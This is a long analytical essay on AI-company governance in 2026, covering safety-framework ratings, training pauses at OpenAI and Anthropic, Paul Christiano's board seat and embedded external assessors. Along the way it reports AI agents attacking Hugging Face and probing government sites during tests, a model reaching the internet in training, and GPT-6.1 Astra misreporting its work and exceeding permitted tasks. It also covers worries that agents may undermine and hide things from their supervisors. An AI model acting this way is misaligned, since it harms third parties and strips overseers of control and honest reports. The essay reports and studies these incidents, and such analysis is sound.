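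Google came last partly because its framework often used discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the researchers scored lower than firm promises. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic replaced the assessed policy in February 2026 and Google added its governance section in April. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scored 38 per cent for governance, ahead of OpenAI. The study discloses this, but it still makes G42's score somewhat less reliable.

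SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but two broader ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, also rates Google DeepMind higher. Both ratings cover more than frameworks, and they include safety research, which helps a company with a large research team.

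The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba got a D−, and the index did not grade Microsoft. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so its low marks are not surprising, but its top two companies broadly match SaferAI's.

These ratings are based mostly on what companies publish, and SaferAI's is based entirely on it. SaferAI checks whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one or whether the company keeps it. A carefully managed company can therefore score below a carelessly managed one that published a longer document. SaferAI's score also doesn't depend on who holds leadership positions, so OpenAI's would stay at 33 per cent if the company replaced Zico Kolter with a banker or ignored every objection he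 raised.

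## Whether safety-minded leaders have changed company decisions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, kept one very capable model from the public and shelved another. They gave safety as a reason each time, and leaders who worry about frontier risk probably influenced some of these decisions. But no public evidence shows that a board, committee or trust forced any of them. The best evidence that such a body has changed anything is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs, has formally requested two delays.

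### A test for influence

A decision is good evidence of safety-minded leaders' influence if it meets three conditions:

- It cost the company something, such as sales, time or a lead over a competitor.
- Leaders who worry about frontier risk argued for it.
- Legal duties, bad publicity, the company's own security and customers' wishes would probably not have produced the same decision without them.

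The third condition is the hardest to meet. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. This must have cost Anthropic sales, but any company would have had to respond to that order, whoever sat on its board.

The test will miss some influence. If managers know that a safety committee would reject a model, they may never propose releasing it, and the committee will have changed the outcome without meeting. People who wrote a safety policy can also affect decisions after they have left the company.

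It also matters who made the decision, because an executive can reverse their own decision to delay a model but not a delay ordered by a committee with a veto.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos at the start of April 2026 but gave only selected organisations access. It said AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the programme began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, among them power and water companies. The company said it would not release the model widely until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse.

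The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the limited release. If so, this is a rare case of the Trust taking part in a decision about a particular model. But managers may already have decided to limit the release, in which case the trustees did not change the outcome. The Trust also could not have relied on its own directors to outvote the rest of the board, because they only became a majority on 14 April, after Anthropic had announced the restriction.

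The restriction kept Anthropic from selling its best model to most customers while competitors were free to catch up. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. A wave of break-ins using Mythos could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. Several of the first partners were also companies Anthropic depends on, and they had an interest in fixing their own software first.

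These reasons might have justified some delay, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have tried a faster release with weaker safeguards. If one person's concern about catastrophe decided the matter, that person was most likely Dario Amodei, who has a safety background and runs the company, since the trustees could only advise him.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It had also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of very serious cyber attacks. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

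The pause cost OpenAI time and money. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stricter security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts cited in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the lost time probably mattered more.

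It is less clear who argued for the pause, because nobody has described the internal discussion. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, is a plausible advocate, since he discussed the pause with reporters and publicly called for "extreme caution" a few weeks later. OpenAI did not mention its Safety and Security Committee when it wrote about the pause on 18 August, or about the restart and Astra's coming release on 1 September.

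OpenAI also had strong reasons to act that did not depend on its leaders' views about extinction. Once it knew that its agents had broken into another company, it could hardly have let similar tests continue unchanged. Members of Congress were also calling for new controls, and an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office discussed a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. But the federal government does not seem to have ordered the delay to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans.

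OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its written account, in which it stopped some work immediately after the attack and said the attack had made better safeguards more urgent. The other part of its explanation is more convincing, because its Preparedness Framework already called for a pause if Astra reached the "Critical" level.

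So a rule OpenAI had already written probably affected what it did in August. OpenAI's preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks from its models, drew up the first version of the framework in 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. If the report is right, the team's work constrained OpenAI even after the team was disbanded, because the rule had its largest known effect shortly afterward.

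OpenAI paused training in September after a model got limited access to the internet during training and contacted an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI also introduced a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds.

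The September pause is weaker evidence of influence than the August one. It followed an obvious security failure and ended soon afterwards, so it looks more like a repair than a decision to slow down. Safety staff may still have affected how much work OpenAI stopped and what it required before restarting.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left in October, argues that the company fixes problems only after they appear and that this guarantees failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where designers plan for accidents that have not happened yet.

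### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Robinson's description fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because OpenAI held the model back before any customer had used it. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks.

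Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off. OpenAI announced the decision at an awkward time, on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic released a new model.

This is the strongest of the OpenAI cases in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model but held it back after tests found specific faults related to loss of control, and a senior safety executive publicly defended the decision. OpenAI could have taken the easier option of releasing the model and describing its flaws in the accompanying documents, as companies often do.

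OpenAI lost time and probably some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept most of what it had paid for. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before and planned to release more soon. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

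OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure that would have made a bad launch that week very damaging. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

Customers' wishes are harder to separate from safety. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts needs to know what the agent has done and wants it to stay within its instructions. People who fear losing control of much more capable systems worry about the same failures. A manager with no interest in frontier risk might therefore have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra as a poor product.

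The public explanation came from management. OpenAI later wrote that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but did not say whether the committee had asked it to. No public evidence connects the decision to Paul Christiano, who had joined the committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before the announcement. He had just written that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, but the test results gave Jain's team a good reason to object without him.

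### Anthropic's abandoned pledge and later pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, Axios reports. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and careful ones could no longer do useful safety work.

A commentator writing as vizierprime, in *Who elected Anthropic*, reads Anthropic's position as a promise to stop only if everyone else does. The essay also points out that Anthropic helps create the competition it cites as its reason for continuing. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the company's continued presence makes the race safer. But a conditional promise protects people least when competition is fiercest, which is when they are most likely to need protection.

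This case shows a limit of having safety-minded people in charge. Anthropic's leaders take the risk seriously, but they dropped the pledge without anyone outside the company forcing them to, presumably because they thought a binding promise to stop would do more harm than good. The old policy required the board to consult the Trust before changing it, though the Trust's appointees held at most three of the board's six seats at the time. No trustee is publicly known to have objected.

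Anthropic then paused some work without the pledge. On 31 August 2026 it said that it had halted cyber evaluations with outside organisations and had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so the pause may again have been a response to a security failure that any company would have had to fix. Anthropic's management announced the pause, and the Trust is not known to have been involved.

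The delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November is a better candidate. It probably meets the first two conditions, since Anthropic lost time and Amodei had publicly argued for slowing down. But outsiders don't have the original schedule, so they cannot tell how much of the delay came from concern about safety and how much from ordinary problems preparing a large training run.

By August, OpenAI had a written rule that required a pause, and the company largely followed it. Anthropic, whose founders have much closer ties to the AI safety community, had removed its rule and paused at its leaders' discretion. Many people would have expected the reverse. Someone who trusts Anthropic's current leaders may not mind, but future leaders will have the same discretion.

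### The Superalignment team

Safety researchers had already learned at OpenAI that promises from a company's leaders may be unreliable. In July 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

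Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

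Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised share. But the promise was vague. OpenAI had said it would provide the computing power over four years, so it could claim that most of it was due later. OpenAI's total supply was also growing quickly, so a fifth of its 2023 supply would soon be a much smaller share of the total.

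Leike had a senior job, a co-leader on the board and a public promise of computing power from OpenAI, but no rule let him demand that computing power. The team also lost its representative on the board when Sutskever gave up his seat after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Fortune describes a paper arguing that the directors who dismissed Altman undermined their own mission, since he stayed while directors and leading researchers who cared about safety left. That may be right about OpenAI, but the field as a whole lost less because Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his alignment research there.

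### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Safety researchers can change how a company works without sitting on its board. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. In an open letter to the safety committee and two other bodies, Korbak and colleagues also credit her with coining the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to a safer speed. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition.

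OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement. It now also requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. Wang was surely not the only person pressing for these changes, but they are good evidence that safety staff's ideas reached company policy.

OpenAI dismissed Wang and her co-authors, Korbak and Balesni, around the start of October. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers replied that they had dealt with outside groups in discussion with board members and senior executives. They also denied being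 the source of a leak to the press.

OpenAI says its investigation found more than the letter discloses, but it won't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may reduce safety staff's influence. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. If her colleagues believe her, directors will hear less from the people who understand the risks best.

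Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He complained that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Four days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's protest may not have prompted the essay, because Amodei's plan committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and the company probably needed more than four days to agree on that.

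Coxon's resignation seems to reflect doubt about what he could achieve from inside. He left the company whose leaders seem closest to his own view of the danger, when they were about to call for a slowdown. That is discouraging for researchers who hope to change a company by staying, although one person's decision cannot show how much influence his colleagues have.

### Whether an overseer has ever blocked a release

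Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust appears to have publicly blocked a model. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In the spring of 2026, however, he testified under oath about the two delays.

A requested delay is weaker than a veto, but it is a formal act by people responsible for safety. No public evidence shows that any of the pauses or restrictions of 2026 involved such a request. To apply the test, we would still need to know which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether managers already expected to miss the planned dates. A two-day wait for missing paperwork and a two-month wait for better protection against biological weapons would both count as delays. Kolter testified before the Hugging Face attack, so his evidence does not cover the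 decisions that followed it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was publicly silent after the attack. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the attack "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). On 10 September, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (CNMO, 2026) reported that Kolter had still not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

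By then, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run and released Astra. It had also published a technical report on the attack, which it called a "warning shot", according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The committee may have approved these decisions after a hard argument, demanded changes in private, or done very little. Directors have good legal reasons to keep quiet during an investigation. But if the committee had forced OpenAI to hold Astra back for an extra week, the public could not have known whether the committee or Altman had chosen the delay.

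Even less is public about the trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releases. If a trustee telephoned Amodei and persuaded him to postpone a launch, the company could announce a later date without mentioning the trustee. In the same article, Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, said it is hard to know how well companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

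Outside assessors will probably not fill this gap. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme announced in November falls far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessing organisations could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

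The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo Research agreed to, under which it will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

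Under these terms, Apollo could still produce useful reports on whether OpenAI's models behave deceptively and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. But Apollo will study models and safeguards, so its reports may never show who asked for a delay or who refused one. The committee could publish much of that information without giving away technical secrets, including how many delays it has requested, how long each one lasted, and whether the chief executive had already agreed to wait.

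## The dispute over who should hold the seats

Members of the AI safety community disagree about whether to join the boards of companies they consider dangerous. Other people ask why this particular community should have seats. Both disputes intensified in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. The community had first tried to influence OpenAI through its board in 2017.

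### Open Philanthropy's seat, 2017 to 2021

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy did not expect its money to make the main difference. It wrote at the time that it was making the grant for the partnership, and especially for the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

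Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI then, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have had no obligation to give the funder a replacement, although Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year.

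Whether the grant succeeded depends on how much of OpenAI's later history it caused. It put Karnofsky, who worried about catastrophe, on the board while OpenAI was small, and it may have helped Toner get the board seat she held when she voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. But Karnofsky was also a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and the grant may have reassured alignment researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* later counted support for the leading companies among the movement's mistakes.

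Outsiders don't know what Karnofsky argued for in board meetings, so it is hard to say whether he changed anything. He left more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the funder had a formal seat and a vote only while the company had little to sell.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano has more formal power than Karnofsky had, though less than some of the press implied. He has a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but not at OpenAI Group, where Axios wrongly reported that he was a director.

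According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is recused from model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI in his government post, but not in his work for OpenAI. The government therefore can't use one of the country's best-known alignment researchers for the job he is most qualified to do there.

Christiano gave his reasons in a personal statement on 9 September. He began with OpenAI's forecast that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, every improvement to them increases the number and quality of the researchers, and he thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power. In that case, the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design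 behind today's language models.

His other concern is how companies train AI agents. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent to get as much reward as it can, and the agent might learn to do that by gathering resources, undermining the people who supervise it and hiding what it has done. He thinks the incidents of 2026 suggest the risk is more than theoretical. He expects that if a company built superintelligence without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and most of them could die.

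Christiano put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He warned that these numbers are his beliefs and do not come from a model. A steady 4 per cent a year would come to about 11.5 per cent over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to nearly 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

Someone who believes this could reasonably refuse any involvement with an AI company. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks developers can do a lot on their own, such as slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about risk and agreeing on shared standards. He also thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, which no director can bring about.

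### Whether safety researchers should take seats

His reasoning fits a more general case for joining, which needs five premises:

- The company will keep building more capable models whether or not safety researchers join its board.
- Someone less able to judge the danger would otherwise take the seat.
- A director in that seat can change what the company does.
- She will still want to change it after several years there.
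- What she achieves inside is worth more than what the community loses outside.

Few people think that one researcher's refusal would stop OpenAI. Richard Ngo raises a different objection, that alignment researchers sped up the companies they feared, but this mostly applies to people who built things. A director who reviews safety tests does not make models more capable. One critic thinks any technical job at OpenAI is unethical because the company will turn the work into capabilities, but still called Christiano's new role defensible.

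The claim that someone less suitable would have taken the seat is also fairly strong in this case. OpenAI had to find a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, so someone was going to get the job, and the Foundation's two previous appointments were bank chiefs. A public refusal by several respected researchers might have embarrassed OpenAI more than any director could. But researchers usually decline such offers in private, and a company needs only one person to accept.

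It is less certain that Christiano can change what OpenAI does. When he announced his appointment, one reader objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, whereas the committee's power is clearest over public releases. Another asked whether the nonprofit could hire safety researchers who did not work for the company. He also has only one vote on the committee. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the board and the company's leaders take these issues, but outsiders cannot check that. Still, expertise may count for more on a small committee than anywhere else at the company, since one member who can explain exactly why a test is inadequate may persuade the others.

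#### Capture

The harshest response to the appointment came from another safety researcher who had once worked with OpenAI. This critic wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity than they should have. The critic argued that the main lesson of the past decade is that AI companies captured the field of AI safety, and that the field will keep failing until its members describe the companies' conduct plainly. The critic thinks Christiano gave up the ability to do so when he joined. The critic also ended their membership of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where many safety researchers work, because Christiano's thinking has influenced its strategy more than anyone else's.

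A director can be captured without being bribed. Suppose she thinks a test for biological weapons was too lenient and wants a two-month delay, but the managers offer two weeks. She could resign and tell the public why, but only once, and she would then have no say over the next model, which will be more dangerous. She accepts the two weeks. She reasons the same way about the next model and the one after it. Three years later she has approved every release, and she could defend each decision on its own.

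A director can protect herself against this by announcing beforehand what would make her resign. Christiano names no such condition in his statement. He says he holds no OpenAI shares, so unlike many insiders, he would not lose money from a long delay. The critic who defended his role trusts him to leave, and to say why, if he concludes the job is no longer worthwhile.

#### The agreement he had signed

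That trust became harder to justify when readers asked Christiano about the agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI in 2021. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the company's standard terms forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars.

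*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the terms. Its list of former staff includes Christiano, by then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and people at Anthropic, Apollo Research and the British government's testing body. The article argues that the public can hardly trust people to evaluate or regulate a company they may have promised not to criticise. When the article came out, only five people had publicly said they had been released from the terms. Piper later said she was quite confident that OpenAI had withdrawn them for nearly everyone.

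In September 2026, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never addressed it publicly. He said he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and owns none now, so the threat to take them away could not have influenced him there. He also disagreed with his critics about what the agreement meant in law and in practice. One reader who had shared their worry found his longer explanation reasonable.

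The contract probably matters little now, but Christiano's years of silence are more relevant. A director who finds something wrong at OpenAI may have to choose between keeping quiet and telling the public, and Christiano kept quiet the one earlier time that outsiders know of. That case involved a private contract and no known danger to anyone, so it is weak evidence of what he would do about an unsafe model.

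#### Losing a public voice

A director also has to be careful about what she says in public. According to readers who discussed the statement with him, Christiano had softened its tone because he was joining the board. Some of them found this almost funny in a month when rogue AI agents were on the front pages. Others thought the statement was stark by his standards, and attributed this to the danger now seeming much closer. His numerical estimates help readers judge his views, since a director can soften his wording without changing them.

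Christiano's move to OpenAI's board may have taken less from public debate than it seems. One reader pointed out that he had mostly stopped commenting in public around the time he joined the government, so he had little left to give up. This defends his latest decision better than it defends the whole path from public writing to government to the board, because few people who share his views used to write as much as he did, and readers who looked for a replacement could not find a close one.

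#### Lending legitimacy

Critics also fear that Christiano's reputation will make OpenAI look safer than it is. He anticipated this concern, saying in his statement that joining is "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices. He says people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can check, which would mean giving the company no credit for appointing him.

OpenAI does claim credit, though. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation calls him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and says that people like him strengthen its governance. Far more people will hear that OpenAI has put a safety expert on its board than will read his disclaimer, and some will believe he has a vote at the company. He could reduce the problem by persuading the committee to publish how many releases it has delayed and for how long, which would give the public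 something to judge by besides his name.

#### Some inside and some outside

Defenders of Christiano's decision do not deny these drawbacks, but they argue that the community can divide the work. Some thoughtful people can join powerful institutions and argue for caution there, giving up their public voice, while others stay independent and say what they think. One participant in the discussion rightly replied that it is crazy for people to have to make this choice, but they still have to make it.

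Dividing the work between insiders and outsiders answers the objection about losing outside critics, if enough people stay outside. It does little to address the risk that the companies capture the insiders, because outsiders can't tell whether an insider is winning arguments in private or has stopped making them. They would need evidence that doesn't depend on the insider's word, such as a dissenting vote that the committee must publish. The arrangement also needs independent researchers who can criticize the companies without jeopardizing their careers, which is difficult when the companies are among the field's largest employers.

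On balance, Christiano's decision to take the seat seems defensible. The seat existed, he understands the evidence better than almost anyone else who might have taken it, and he has no shares to protect. The case for taking a seat is weaker for researchers with large shareholdings, or when the seat carries no power to stop anything. Christiano's case would be stronger if he told the public what would make him leave.

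### Whether the community should have seats at all

A safety researcher who cannot be swayed by money might still be the wrong person to represent the public. The case for giving seats to people from the AI safety community in particular depends on three claims, all of which critics dispute: that catastrophic risk deserves dedicated representation on a board, that few people outside the community can judge that risk, and that the community's members would use their position for everyone's benefit.

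#### Present harms

Many people who study AI ethics think the safety community neglects harms that are already happening. This matters at OpenAI because its safety committee also oversees chatbots' effects on mental health, and an expert on loss of control over AI has no special ability to judge whether a chatbot is good for a lonely teenager.

That is a reason to appoint other kinds of experts too. The OpenAI Foundation's board has eleven members, so one or two alignment researchers would leave plenty of room for a child psychiatrist. The two groups also want some of the same things from a company, such as enough time to test a model before its launch and honest reports when the tests go badly. They compete more directly for seats on a committee of five, where appointing one kind of expert leaves less room for another.

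#### Small, unelected and alike

Outsiders have good reason to call the community small. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation that paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, served as one of Anthropic's original trustees, tested models for the US government and returned to OpenAI as an overseer. He may have done each job well, but the public might expect a funder, two competing companies and a government agency to check one another, and they do that less effectively when the same few people move between them.

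The complaint that nobody elected the directors from the safety community also applies to every other director, including the bankers on OpenAI's board. It has more force against people in the safety community because they often claim to act for humanity as a whole, and few bankers make that claim.

The charge that everyone in the community thinks alike is less accurate. For years, its two best-known thinkers on alignment were probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the problem was so hard that it needed new theoretical foundations, and Christiano, who thought there was a reasonable chance of aligning systems much like the ones companies were already building. Community members also disagreed about Christiano's appointment, and their argument turned into a quarrel about whether effective altruists as a group had been dishonest about AI companies.

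The companies and their overseers choose the directors, however, and they are unlikely to pick anyone who wants the business to stop. None of the directors or trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly campaigns for a halt. The community members who join a board are therefore those willing to work with the company, and they may agree with one another much more than the community as a whole does. People who want a ban on superintelligence are no better represented at OpenAI now than they were before Christiano arrived.

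#### Too much influence already

Some critics think the safety community should hold fewer positions of power. Its members founded Anthropic and led important research at OpenAI. They also advise governments, and their main funder has spent heavily on AI policy. If they exaggerate the danger, they could help concentrate AI in a few companies, which Yann LeCun considers the greater risk.

Little of the community's influence comes from board seats. Only three of the 22 directors and trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic come from the field, and two are founders who would be there anyway. Directors also have legal duties and can usually be removed. Neither constraint applies to funders and informal advisers, so critics who worry about unaccountable influence should probably worry more about them than about directors, whose seats are public.

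#### Competence and independence

Another group of critics thinks membership in the safety community is the wrong qualification for a director, though they have nothing against the community itself. On this view, a director needs to understand the evidence, have no stake in the answer and have enough time for the job. Membership guarantees none of these. Dario Amodei, for example, understands the evidence as well as anyone, but his fortune in Anthropic shares gives him a stake in the answer.

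Before Anthropic went public, two people who disagreed about its Long-Term Benefit Trust argued over who should hold the seats. The Trust's defender, who had served on nonprofit boards and similar bodies for about a decade, complained that safety researchers criticise corporate governance without knowing how it normally works or why lawyers designed it that way. The defender added that the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, at least under Anthropic's policy at the time.

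The critic answered that the normal work of a board would be far too weak for a technology that might transform the world. The critic's remedies included:

- trustees who work full time and spend much of it talking to employees and outside experts;
- staff who work for the Trust and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss;
- an alignment researcher without shares who reports directly to the trustees;
- a promise from Amodei to his employees that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him.

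If he worked full-time and had independent advisers, Ben Bernanke, a former central banker, might oversee Anthropic better than a part-time alignment researcher who depends on the managers for information. This is a strong argument against treating a safety background as sufficient, but a weaker one against having any safety researchers on the board. The advisers would probably come from the same small community as those researchers, and the trustees would have to decide which advisers to believe when they disagreed.

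### Checks from outside

Christiano's own advice to judge companies by what outsiders can verify suggests that both disputes may matter less than people think. If outsiders could inspect the models and had the power to stop one, it would matter less who sat on the board. At the moment, they often cannot finish an inspection. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a way round all of that model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's word that the fix worked.

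#### Embedded assessors

The closest thing to an inspection so far is OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors, who come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Before the programme began, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that independent assessments guard against blind spots and increase transparency.

Apollo has the most detailed plan. Mowshowitz lists the four claims it will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be visible. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

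The complaints are mostly about access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team meets. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. METR proposed in October that assessors should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the published terms.

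The rules about conversations between assessors and employees may matter most. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with the employee. An employee worried about her manager will probably not contact Apollo under that rule. OpenAI replies that its procedures let assessors get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

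Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the four organisations are good choices, while saying clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, is less generous and calls the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

Better access would not solve everything. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

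Assessors therefore depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation. After they were dismissed, Korbak and colleagues warned OpenAI's overseers that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to give outside auditors less access. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety groups, because the rules were no longer clear.

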